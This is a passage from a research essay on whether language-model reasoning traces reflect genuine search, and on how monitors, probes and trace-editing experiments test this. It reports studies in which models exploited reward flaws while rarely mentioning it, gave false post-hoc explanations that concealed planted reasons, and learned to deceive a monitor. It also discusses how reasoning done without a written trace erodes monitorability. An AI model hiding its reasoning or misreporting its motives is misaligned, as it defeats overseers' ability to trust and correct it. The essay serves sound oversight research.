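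The training method helps explain this. During fine-tuning, the model learns to predict each token of the solver's text from the tokens before it, which are also the solver's. The phrase "none matches, drop" is therefore always true there, and the model can predict it well without learning the comparison that justifies it. The training loss, which measures prediction error, fell almost to zero while accuracy on new puzzles did not change. Once the model had to continue from its own text, it wrote the phrase whether or not it was true. Patel calls this "verdict-as-token".

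Cryptarithms also require a model to keep track of what it has ruled out. Patel's program, which deduces the answer step by step without guessing, solved only one of 659 puzzles. A faithful trace for the others must therefore contain guesses, dead ends and a record of both. In one round of the experiments, 69% of the traces repeated an earlier attempt exactly.

To test this explanation, Patel revealed the key that matches symbols to digits and trained the model again. Accuracy was 0.03 without the key, 0.048 with half of it and 0.57 with all of it. This supports the view that the search was the obstacle, though the key also makes the puzzle shorter and easier in other ways. The test used only 42 puzzles, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

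Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, found a related fault in small transformers trained on search records. The task was to make a set of logical clauses true by setting variables to true or false. Outside software worked out the consequences of each choice and exposed any contradiction, so the transformer only had to choose the next step or go back. That decision should depend only on the current state. When the researchers paired identical states reached by different routes, a standard transformer chose the same action for both states in only 71% of pairs. A version that could not attend to earlier steps did so in every pair.

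This suggests checking whether a model evaluates a state the same way each time its trace returns to it. If the state is labelled a dead end the first time and promising the second, with no new information in between, at least one label is wrong. A model that evaluates states by their contents should be consistent.

### From demonstrations to reinforcement learning

Patel's title claims more than the experiments support. Gandhi et al. and Li et al. also trained models on written searches, and those models learned to search in text to a useful degree. In Countdown, the remaining numbers fit on one line, and a model can check a verdict with a few sums. In a cryptarithm, it must keep track of many partial assignments across several equations. The failure Patel reports may therefore be specific to searches that involve tracking a lot of information. In the body of the paper, Patel does limit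 the claim to a particular class of procedures.

Large-scale reinforcement learning also differs from fine-tuning on demonstrations because the model learns from its own attempts, so a false verdict that discards the right branch can keep it from earning the reward. Results on Patel's eight-bit task give some reason to expect that learning from its own attempts helps. Hand-written traces brought accuracy to only about 0.05. Patel then fine-tuned the model on its own successful attempts, which raised accuracy from 0.526 to 0.678 and cut the share of traces that hit the length limit from 18.6% to 0.2%.

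Patel also tried reinforcement learning on cryptarithms, but the average reward on the real puzzles was at most 0.004, so there were almost no successes to reinforce. A stronger starting model and far more attempts per puzzle might overcome this. Two larger models that Patel tested without fine-tuning also did poorly. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved one of 20 sampled puzzles, and Nemotron-Super reached the token limit on all 20. But that limit was 7,680 tokens, and current reasoning models can use several times as many.

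The cryptarithm result is therefore weak evidence about whether the strongest released models search. It does show that a model can write a trace with the layout of a search and nearly perfect arithmetic while most of its verdicts are wrong. That warning to readers carries over much better to the strongest models, because reinforcement learning on answers penalises wrong verdicts only when they change the answer.

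### Correct answers with invalid traces

If correct answers reliably came with valid traces, readers could check the answer and trust the trace. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They used artificial school mathematics problems about quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of manatees in a salt marsh and the number of organs in a manatee. They trained small models (124 million parameters) only on valid traces without unneeded steps.

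Their checker applies four tests. The trace must define every name before using it, compute each quantity from the right inputs, get the arithmetic right and end with the quantity the question asks for. The second test is the strictest. If a step should add Q and *w* but adds A and *w* instead, the trace fails even if A and Q are both 21.

The models had trained on problems of up to 15 operations. At 15 operations, 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. More than half of the invalid traces at 23 operations passed every check that a reader could make without going back to the problem. Most of the others did not follow the required format.

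The 31.6% figure depends on an all-or-nothing standard, in which one wrong input makes a long trace invalid. Scoring each step separately would give a better result. But the rise matters more than the level, because a reader who has learned to trust traces on familiar problems may be wrong to trust them on longer ones. The link between traces and answers can also change during training. In the small transformers of *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), correct answers often came with skipped or contradictory steps early in training, and the steps and answers became consistent later.

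The lack of unneeded steps in such traces, which earlier researchers took as a sign of planning, is also weak evidence. When Puduppully and colleagues trained models on traces that computed every quantity, needed or not, the share of traces without unneeded steps at 15 operations fell from 99.9% to 40.2%. When they asked the original model about a different quantity in the same problem, it sometimes computed extra quantities, and 89–97% of these were steps towards the original question's answer, so the model had partly learned which quantities questions usually ask about.

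Some models do well even after training on traces that belong to other problems. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Their traces came from A*, a search algorithm that gives each cell the score

f = g + h

where *g* is the number of steps taken to reach the cell and *h* is an estimate of the number still to go. A* always expands the cell with the lowest score, and its log is exact enough for a program to check. Models trained on correct logs sometimes wrote invalid ones and still found a correct path. Models trained on logs swapped between mazes did about as well, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy without making the traces more valid. A related position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), reports that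 this also held for models trained on swapped logs, whose traces remained almost entirely invalid.

How much a trace's meaning matters seems to depend on the task. On the school mathematics problems, models trained on swapped traces answered 82% correctly within the training range, but models that wrote no trace answered 88% correctly, so the swapped traces probably didn't help. On longer problems, the swapped-trace models did hardly better than one that always answered zero, while the model trained on valid traces still got 58% right at 23 operations.

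Puduppully and colleagues got a different result when they scrambled the words in only the first 30% of each training trace's sentences. On problems with 15 operations, the resulting model got 75% right, compared with 25% with no trace, although none of its traces passed the checker. An invalid trace can therefore still contain useful work, so a low score from the checker does not show that the model did no reasoning.

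### Long traces and hard problems

Outsiders often see only a trace's token count, so it matters whether a longer trace means more search. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested this with mazes, where the length of the A* log measures exactly how much work the algorithm needs. They trained a model on 500,000 mazes from one generator, and it solved 80% of new mazes of the same kind.

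On those mazes, the length of the model's traces roughly followed the length of the A* logs, but this relation disappeared on a structurally different kind of maze. On empty grids, which have no walls, the model found a valid path in only 5 of 100, and on some it wrote until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens.

We can learn little about models that succeed from the output length of a model that fails on 95 of 100 problems. A long trace may mean only that a problem is unfamiliar, or that the model keeps checking the same answer. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues give an example in which the open-weight model Qwen3-32B works out that the answer to a counting problem is 16, then checks that answer 13 times without changing it. A token count would make this look like a lot of thought, but a search record would show many returns and no new candidate answers.

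### Search trees from open-weight models

Researchers have also mapped the traces of much larger, general-purpose models. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had models play four-in-a-row on a board of four rows and nine columns. They excluded closed models because the summaries those models provide omit intermediate steps, leaving 9,696 traces from 14 models. They used GPT-5 to list every move a model considered in each trace, along with the replies the model anticipated, and checked a sample of the resulting trees against human annotations.

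The traces contained trees, and models with larger trees tended to win more often. When gpt-oss-120b ran at high instead of medium reasoning effort, its trees grew and it won more games. But the trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.78 moves, compared with an estimated four to six for human players. Once the researchers accounted for how many first moves a model considered, depth did not help predict its win rate.

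They then asked how the models used the trees. In standard game search, a program scores the positions at the ends of the branches and passes the scores back up, assuming that each player picks the best move available. Chen and colleagues let the influence of deeper positions vary. At the model's own turn, the value of a position *s* was

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max V(s′)

where *h(s)* is a score for the position itself and *s′* stands for the positions that can follow. At the opponent's turn, the minimum replaces the maximum. A γ of 1 means that the player relies entirely on looking ahead, and a γ of 0 means that the player ignores everything after the first move. The value that best fitted the models' choices was close to 0 for every model. Experiments in which the researchers deleted parts of the traces pointed the same way.

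These models wrote down candidate moves and compared them, which is part of a search, but they made little use of the deeper lines. This may be sensible if their predictions become unreliable after a move or two. The finding also depends on how well the researchers' scoring formula captures what the models look for, and it comes from a single game. Measuring the depth of the tree would have made these models look like better planners than they were, so anyone coding traces should check whether evaluations deep in a branch change the choice at the top.

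In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026) divided traces into sequences of small operations, such as computing a distance or finding the nearest city on a route. They sorted the activations of Microsoft's Phi-4 into 50 groups and had GPT-4o label each group from the text around its tokens. They could then compare which operations Phi-4 and its reasoning version use, and in what order. Reasoning training appeared to improve how the model combined these operations. Such a sequence can reveal a repeated pattern of proposing and checking, but the labels do not show whether a check reached the right verdict.

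### What monitors and human readers miss

Most readers of traces have no solver to help them, so they judge the text themselves or have another language model judge it. To test how well this works, Ivanova and colleagues built nine tasks whose answers do not depend on anyone's interpretation. In one, the reader sees part of a trace and predicts whether the model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. The researchers found the answer by letting the model continue from the same point 50 times. In other tasks, the reader judges whether a user's opinion or a hint attributed to a Stanford professor changed the model's answer.

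*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* reports in its abstract that both human reviewers and language models with carefully tuned prompts often did no better than chance. The tasks do not directly test whether a model searches, but one involves predicting whether the reasoning is about to end, and knowing when to stop is part of a search. The language models failed badly on this task. Some versions of the GPT-5.2 monitor predicted that the reasoning was about to end in nearly every trace, when this was true of only half.

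Simpler methods did much better there. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes scored above 0.90 even when their training data came from other kinds of problem. Classifiers based only on word frequencies also beat the monitors, so the text contained some of the signal that GPT-5.2 had missed. In the researchers' detailed account, probes and word-frequency classifiers performed better on six of the nine tasks.

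No method was best on every task. On the professor's hint task, GPT-5.2 did best on familiar kinds of question, but one of the probes did best on a new kind. In predicting how confident a model would later say it was, every method was close to chance on unfamiliar problems. A combination of all the methods beat human reviewers on six of the seven tasks in the comparison. Since probes need access to activations, outsiders can use them only on open-weight models.

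The researchers chose tasks where reading the trace was likely to fail, so the results do not give a general error rate for readers. But they show that a reader's confident impression of a trace needs to be checked against known answers before anyone relies on it.

### What a correct trace can still establish

Traces can still be informative. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found misleading traces on ordinary prompts but stresses that most traces are faithful and informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors that read the trace far outperform those that see only a model's actions and outputs, and that longer traces make monitoring easier. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot tested 11 models with hints about the answer. The models often followed simple hints without saying so, but seldom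 did so when using the hint required computation, possibly because models need to write down their work on hard problems.

A stronger argument holds even if the trace is unfaithful. If a model solves a new puzzle and a program confirms that every move in its trace is legal and every verdict correct, then the model has produced a valid search, whatever happened in its activations, so it must have some means of producing one. Luck is a poor explanation for a long trace. If a model had an 80% chance of getting each verdict right without using the puzzle's state, and the verdicts were independent, it would get 40 in a row right only about once in 7,500 attempts. But the reader also needs to know how many traces someone looked through to find this one, and whether the puzzle was in the training data.

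A run of invalid traces is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a run of valid traces is that the model has it. When a trace is invalid, the model may still have worked out the answer in its activations and written the text badly.

A model can search well on one kind of puzzle without having a general search process. The winners of Patel's competition reached an overall score of 0.92, compared with about 0.85 for Patel, by having their model memorise a catalogue of 4,205 patterns of repeated symbols. For each pattern, the catalogue lists the operations and digits that could produce it. The model recalls the candidates for one equation, then checks them against the other equations in its trace and drops any that fail. This is a real search, and its traces could score well on legal moves, verdicts and revisits, but the candidates come from a table that works for only one family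 of puzzles.

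## Checking that the answer comes from the written reasoning

A trace can contain a valid search that had no part in producing the answer. The model may have computed the answer in its activations before it wrote the first line, then written a search that ends at that answer. Reading the trace cannot rule this out, because the text could look the same either way. A causal intervention gives better evidence. The researcher changes one part of the trace, lets the model continue from the altered text and measures how the answer changes.

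### Editing a trace

Let *x* be the problem, *z* the trace and *a* the answer that the model usually gives after writing *z*. If *z′* is an edited version of the trace, the effect of the edit is

effect = P(a | x, z) − P(a | x, z′)

The same trace can lead to different answers on different runs, so researchers run the model many times to estimate the probability of the answer with the original trace and with the edited one. If the two probabilities are nearly equal, the edit had little effect on the answer.

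In the invented trace for making 17 from 3, 4 and 5, the model wrongly rejected 4 × 5 at step 2 and found 3 × 4 + 5 at step 6. Starting with either 4 × 5 or 3 × 4 can lead to 17, so the answer can show which part of the text the model relied on.

| Edit | Result if the model uses the text | Result if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace after step 5 and demand an answer | Wrong answer, or a guess | 3 × 4 + 5 straight away |
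| Delete step 3, cut after step 5 and let the model continue | It often tries 3 + 5 again | It tries 3 + 5 no more often than before |
| Change step 2 to "20 − 3 = 17. Yes" | It stops and answers 4 × 5 − 3 | It still answers 3 × 4 + 5 |
| Insert steps from another puzzle before step 6 | It gets confused, or says that the numbers don't belong | It carries on as if nothing had happened |
| Add to the question that a professor suggests 4 × 5 − 3 | It mentions the suggestion and checks it | It gives the professor's answer and never mentions the suggestion |

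Each of these tests has a weakness. A correct answer after the reasoning is cut short shows that the model can manage without the remaining steps, but not that it ignored them when it had them. Someone who can add two prices in their head may still read the total off a receipt. The cut also has to come before the model writes the solution, because a correct answer is expected once the solution is on the page.

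Corrupting a step in the trace can give ambiguous results, because the model may correct the error. Suppose a researcher changes "3 × 4 = 12" to "3 × 4 = 14" and the model still answers correctly. It may have ignored the line, or read it and corrected the mistake. If it writes "wait, that should be 12", it was clearly reading its trace, but a correct answer without such a comment is harder to interpret. This is why the test suggested in the table changes a false verdict to a true one, which leaves the model nothing to correct.

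Inserting a step the model didn't write can be a misleading test. If the model has never written anything like the inserted passage, it may react to the oddness of the text, and the answer may change for reasons that have little to do with how the model uses its own steps. One control is to insert an equally odd passage that has no bearing on the answer. Another is to resample the original step until the model writes a different one, and use that as the replacement.

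Deleting steps one at a time is misleading when a trace repeats itself. Suppose a model works out a result twice and gives the right answer with probability 0.95. Deleting either calculation lowers the probability only to 0.94, so each seems unimportant, but deleting both lowers it to 0.40. In an example from Ivanova and colleagues, Qwen3-32B checked one answer 13 times, and deleting any single check would probably appear to have no effect.

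Most of these experiments need the raw trace and a way to make the model continue from altered text, which in practice means an open-weight model. With a closed model, an outsider can still change the question but cannot edit a hidden trace.

### Steps that make no difference

According to Quanta Magazine, a 2025 paper by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, including Weiyan Shi, found that between 30% and 60% of the thinking steps of leading open models had "minimal causal impact" on their answers to benchmark mathematics questions. Removing half the steps barely hurt performance. Shi advised being careful when reviewing chains of thought, since they may not be linked to the final output.

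That is a good reason not to treat every line as part of the cause of the answer. It is weaker evidence against search, because a real search also contains many steps that the answer can do without. After a program finds its way out of a maze, deleting its record of dead ends doesn't change the route, even though that record kept the program from going down the same corridors again during the search. A measure of each step's influence on the final answer, given everything else in the trace, would therefore give an accurate record of a failed branch a score close to zero.

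Someone testing for search should therefore also measure how each step affects the next. After a branch fails, the model should become less likely to try it again, and deleting the record of the failure should make a retry more likely. If the model chooses the same next candidate with or without the record of what it has ruled out, it is not using that record as a search would. The second edit in the table is a small version of this test.

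How much the answer depends on the written reasoning also varies with the model and the task. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 work by Lanham and colleagues in which language models sometimes ignored their chain of thought altogether when giving the final answer. A result from one set of questions is a poor guide to another, particularly if the first set was easy enough for the model to answer without written reasoning.

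### Planting a reason inside the trace

Hao and colleagues tested whether models follow a reason that someone else has inserted into their trace, and whether they report doing so afterwards. They wrote 50 requests for lists of five, such as the greatest scientists of the 20th century or the most famous beverage companies. These requests have no single right answer, but the models' lists varied very little. Albert Einstein appeared in over 99% of the lists of scientists.

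The researchers then put a hint at the start of the trace, a sentence telling the model to leave out the expected item. In the extreme version, written mostly in capitals, the reason was that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. In the plausible version, it was that pseudoscientific groups and political propaganda had co-opted his name. The model continued the trace from there as if it had written the hint itself. Each model answered each request 100 times without a hint and 100 times with each kind of hint, for a total of 45,000 samples across the three models.

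| Model | Item kept, no hint | Item kept, extreme hint | Item kept, plausible hint | Admitted extreme hint | Admitted plausible hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The planted text changed the answers. The effect was smallest for DeepSeek-R1 with plausible hints, but even then the expected item disappeared from more than half of the lists. So a trace is not always an explanation added after the model has decided.

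But the planted sentence in this experiment states a decision about the output ("I should avoid Einstein"), which the model only has to follow. A line in a proof or a puzzle has to be combined with other lines to produce a result, so it is harder to follow and perhaps easier to ignore. The extreme hints also show that the oddness of the text can itself affect the answer, because DeepSeek-R1 followed hints written as shouting about hating humans more often than mild objections.

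The last two columns come from a follow-up question that asked the model why it left the item out. Across all three models, more than 90% of the replies about extreme hints did not acknowledge the planted reason. The models gave other reasons, such as including more diverse fields. One reply described the instruction in the model's private "think" section, so the model evidently still had access to the text in that case.

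It is not entirely clear which samples this rate covers. Hao and colleagues describe asking the follow-up question when the expected item had disappeared, but they also count a follow-up for each of the 30,000 samples with a hint. If they asked it every time, some of the questions were about items the model had listed. This hardly affects the result, because even if all the admissions came from lists without the item, the rate of non-disclosure for extreme hints would only fall from about 92% to about 91%.

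These experiments are strong evidence against asking a model to explain its reasoning, but they are not evidence that its trace left something out. The trace contained, in plain words, the true reason Einstein was missing. The model gave the false account afterwards, when asked about itself. The distinction matters a good deal with closed models, where an outsider has only the answer, a summary and the option of asking.

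Hao and colleagues also found that directions in the models' activations associated with deception and sycophancy became strongly active while the models wrote the false explanations. They take this as a sign of a systematic pattern, and it may be one. But these directions could also become active for any text that sounds like an excuse, so the finding does not establish that the models intended to deceive anyone.

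### Hints in the question

Researchers can test whether a trace leaves out a reason by putting that reason in the question. Anthropic did this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) by asking each multiple-choice question with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. Some hints were harmless, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an answer. Others appeared to give the model improper access to the answer key.

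When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so a faithful trace should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers at first raised the share of traces that mentioned the hint, but this share levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. This is consistent with doubts that rewarding correct answers is enough to make traces faithful.

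In another part of the study, Anthropic trained models in settings where they could earn the reward by exploiting a flaw, for example by choosing whatever answer a hint indicated, even when that answer was wrong. The models learned to exploit the flaw on nearly every problem, but in most of the settings, they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of their traces.

A hint study cannot show that the rest of the trace was useless, and it also has confounds. A model may change its answer by chance between two runs, so the researchers had to estimate how often that happened and allow for it. A hint may also draw the model's attention to an option for which the model then finds a good argument. A trace containing only that argument is incomplete rather than false.

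The largest limitation is that copying a hinted letter takes almost no work, so the model does not need to write anything down. In Dhoot's experiments, models seldom concealed hints that they had to use in a computation, which suggests that the 25% and 39% figures would not hold for a long search. The figures do show that a trace can omit a simple factor that decided the answer, such as the surface cue that makes a shortcut work.

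### How a trace can drive the answer and misreport the reason

The same trace can control the answer, as in one experiment, and omit what influenced that answer, as in the other. Suppose that a hint inclines a model towards option C. The model writes an argument for C without mentioning the hint, then reads its own argument and answers C. Cutting out the argument would change the answer, so the trace is part of the cause, but it is still a wrong account of why the model chose C.

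A transplant can separate the two routes from the hint to the answer. The researcher takes a trace that the model wrote with the hint and attaches it to the same question without the hint. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model gives these results:

| Question | Trace | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | Written without the hint | 0.10 |
| Hint | Written with the hint | 0.70 |
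| No hint | Written with the hint | 0.60 |

The hint raises the probability of C by 0.60. When the hint is removed but the trace it influenced is kept, 0.50 of that increase remains. Most of the hint's effect therefore passes through the trace, although the trace never mentions the hint. The other 0.10 depends on the model seeing the hint when it answers.

The same thing could happen with search. A model might recognise a puzzle as similar to one in its training data and therefore write the right candidate third. The trace would then show two rejected candidates followed by a success, and deleting the success would change the answer, even though the model did not find the candidate by searching. Passing an intervention test shows that the text affects the answer. Showing that the candidates came from a general search process also requires testing the model on new problems where recognition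 would not help.

Developers can strengthen the link between trace and answer by training for it. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, with two co-authors, added a training stage that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

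Here *H(Y)* is the uncertainty about the output and *H(Y | Z)* is the uncertainty that remains after reading the trace. The method needs no monitor and no labelled examples. It made traces easier to monitor again in three models whose traces had become less useful. Training had compressed the traces of one of these models, and another had learned to deceive a monitor. In models without these kinds of problems, the method made the trace more relevant to the final answer.

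How strongly a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is partly a result of training, so results from one model may not hold for its successor. A trace can also predict the answer without giving a true account of the reasons for it, as when the whole trace is "the answer is C".

### Measuring what a model can do without a trace

These tests all start from a written trace, but researchers can also remove the trace and see which problems the model still solves. It solves those from memory or through unwritten reasoning, meaning computation in the activations that never appears as text.

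Researchers put such results on a common scale by using the time a person needs for the same tasks. If a model that must answer at once solves half of the tasks that take a person three minutes, its time horizon without a trace is three minutes. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks and does not imply that the network does the equivalent of three minutes of human thought. A model that has memorised many similar problems may score well without much reasoning of any kind.

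Testers find the horizon by fitting a curve to successes and failures on tasks of many lengths. After a correction for lucky guesses, the usual curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half.

*Think Fast* (2026) applied this method to more than 30,000 questions from tests of mathematics, puzzles, programming and other skills. It estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 3.0 minutes, with a very wide interval of 0.84 to 62 minutes. The researchers' median forecast, based on the trend since 2019, was that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

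### GPT-6 Astra's time horizon

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to have reached the later of those levels in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), a follow-up to *Think Fast*, reports Astra's results on 37 of the same benchmarks. The testers instructed Astra to give the answer as its first token, set its reasoning effort to low and checked that it used no hidden reasoning tokens. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points.

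Astra did so well that the testers could no longer measure its horizon properly. It scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, and the suite had too few long tasks to show where Astra would start to fail. The ordinary fit to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with a *k* of only 0.276. That curve is so flat that it implies Astra, without writing anything down, would solve about 35% of tasks that take a person 24 hours.

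The testers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every one. This lowered the horizon to about 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had already mastered gave 9 minutes, which is probably too low because it discards many of Astra's best results. The testers concluded that the horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

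A reader of the study objected that the result depended mainly on the assumption about the imaginary tasks, and asked what evidence supported it. The reply was that a curve through mastered benchmarks is also uninformative, and that Astra still did badly on some fairly short puzzles, so it would surely fail longer versions of them. That seems a reasonable argument for the direction of the correction, but its size is still a choice. When the number and length of the imaginary benchmarks were varied, the central estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

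Adding the imaginary benchmarks makes less difference under a stricter standard. Astra solved 80% of tasks that take humans 1 minute on the real short-answer benchmarks, and 80% of tasks that take 1.5 minutes with the imaginary ones added. So Astra can solve some quite long problems without a trace, but is reliable only on short ones.

Results in mathematics are easier to compare. On competition problems alone, the September study estimated Astra's horizon at 24 minutes, with an interval from 17 to 41. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also measured how well models do mathematics without written reasoning, for *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes,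 compared with at most about 6 minutes for the models the Institute had tested earlier. Two teams using different problems found roughly the same level, which makes the jump much more convincing than the pooled estimate alone does.

For the question of search, the differences between tasks are more useful than any single horizon.

| Task, answered without a trace | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
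| Chains of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Tower of London, a planning puzzle | 37% | 70% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, an arithmetic grid puzzle | 3% | 15% |

Astra followed chains of up to ten look-ups without a mistake, so it can do many dependent steps in its activations. But each step in such a chain determines the next. Astra improved only a little on Sudoku and KenKen, which usually require a solver to hold several possibilities open and rule them out against one another. Overall, the scores suggest that Astra's unwritten reasoning is much better at long sequences of steps than at keeping track of alternatives. The chess result is evidence against this, although a strong player can often recognise the winning move in a puzzle without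 searching for it.

Even these scores may understate what Astra can do when it writes. The researchers also tried adding meaningless counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on) to the end of the question. With 500 numbers, Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by 12.4 points. The numbers contain nothing about the problem, but the network does some computation at every token and can apparently use it to work on the problem. Counting did not help on look-ups, where Astra already had full marks, and on one test of strategic reasoning, ten numbers lowered the score by 14 points.

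This agrees with the 2024 New York University study described in Quanta Magazine, in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. It also means that the deletion experiments have a confound. When a researcher removes half a trace, the model loses both the content of those steps and the computation that went with them, so either loss could explain a drop in accuracy. A researcher can separate the two by replacing the deleted steps with the same amount of filler. If accuracy recovers, the drop came from losing the computation rather than the content.

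### Recurrent depth and the dispute about Astra

A transformer sends each token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use the results of the one before. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the network can do before it produces a token. Writing a trace is one way around this limit, because each new token brings another pass through the stack.

Recurrent depth is another way for a model to do more successive computation before each token. A network with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers repeatedly and feeds the output of each round into the next without writing it as text. If the network has 4 layers at the start, 8 in the loop and 4 at the end, ten rounds of the loop give it 4 + 10 × 8 + 4 = 88 layers of successive computation, although it stores the parameters of only 16.

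In the simplified transformer of Ye and colleagues, running three layers twice would raise the limit on path length from 27 steps to 729, but the network would still have to learn a method that works when the same layers are used twice. The possibility is not only theoretical, because researchers have reported an internal search circuit in one latent-reasoning model, which does its intermediate reasoning in activations instead of text.

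People began arguing publicly about whether Astra works this way within days of its release. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who wrote that Astra appeared to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head" and called this extremely concerning. There were also reports that OpenAI might have deliberately limited how visible the model's reasoning was to improve its abilities, though TNW noted on 5 September that the company had not confirmed this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

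The claim about recurrent depth is separate, and its public basis is press reporting. Raschka (2026) referred to "architecture rumors" a few days later in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. On 5 December, draganover (2026) still wrote in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that Astra was "reportedly" a looped transformer, and cited an article in The Information.

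Astra's scores don't show whether it uses recurrent depth. We would expect recurrent depth to produce large gains on look-up chains, but other changes could also produce gains there. An ordinary network with more layers could do more dependent steps before each token, and a better-trained network might use the same layers more efficiently. The tests do show that Astra can do far more without a trace than GPT-5.5, which matters more for judging a trace than how OpenAI achieved it.

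### What makes unwritten reasoning stronger

OpenAI has since studied which parts of development have this effect. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) examined pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text. They measured what a model can do without a trace and how well it can control what it writes in one.

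Unwritten reasoning improved with lower perplexity in the base model and with some changes of architecture. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens, to which the model gave the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, it is

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. The purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity, so if lower perplexity leads to more unwritten reasoning, developers will get more of that reasoning whether they want it or not.

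draganover collects evidence for the same relationship and argues that every leading developer should publish its models' perplexities alongside their horizons without a trace, as OpenAI has done. The correlation leaves the cause open, since models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer. For predicting the next model this may not matter much, because developers usually improve all of these together.

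In OpenAI's study, reinforcement learning and model-generated data could instead increase a model's control over its trace. A model with more control is better at leaving something out, or at writing in a particular style, when there is reason to. This makes it harder to tell from the trace whether the model searched. The model could omit alternatives that it considered, or write a convincing series of alternatives because training had favoured that style.

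Pachocki and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but they still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale them up. This is a significant admission from the company that first hid its traces partly so that it could monitor them.

### When a trace contains no search

Suppose a model solves a hard puzzle and its trace goes directly to the solution without considering alternatives. For an early reasoning model, this would have been fairly good evidence that it had not searched, because it could do so little without writing. For a current model, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely a model that did search would be to leave no sign of it in the trace.

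To use invented numbers, a model that does not search might produce such a trace with probability 0.9, and a searching model that has to write its candidates down might produce one with probability 0.05. A reader who began with even odds should then put the probability of search at about 5%. If the searching model can do much of the search in its activations, the 0.05 might become 0.6. The same trace would then be only weak evidence against search, leaving its probability at 40%.

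Before interpreting a trace, a tester should check how well the model solves similar problems without one. Astra gets every look-up chain right without a trace, so a trace with no intermediate look-ups is almost no evidence of how it found the answer. On KenKen, it scores 15% without a trace. If it solved most KenKen puzzles with a trace, the text or the extra computation would have to be helping, and a control that replaced the text with filler could show which. A trace with no rejected candidates would then be much stronger evidence that Astra didn't search, at least if the text turned out to matter.

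A model that scores well without writing a trace may be relying on memory, heuristics or recognition, any of which can produce an answer at once. For a one-minute puzzle, these are more likely explanations than a complete search in the model's activations, so high scores alone don't show that such a search took place. But if a model can solve puzzles without writing out its reasoning, the absence of search in its traces is weaker evidence about how it solves them.

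When a model can reason well without writing, a valid written search is also weaker evidence that the answer came from that search, because the model might have found the answer without it. For open-weight models, editing the trace can help show whether the answer depends on it. Outsiders can't edit the traces of closed models, but they can still compare answers with and without a trace, as the testers of Astra did. This comparison requires only problems and answers, but it relies on the developer to count hidden tokens honestly.

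## Designing out-of-distribution tests that need no trace

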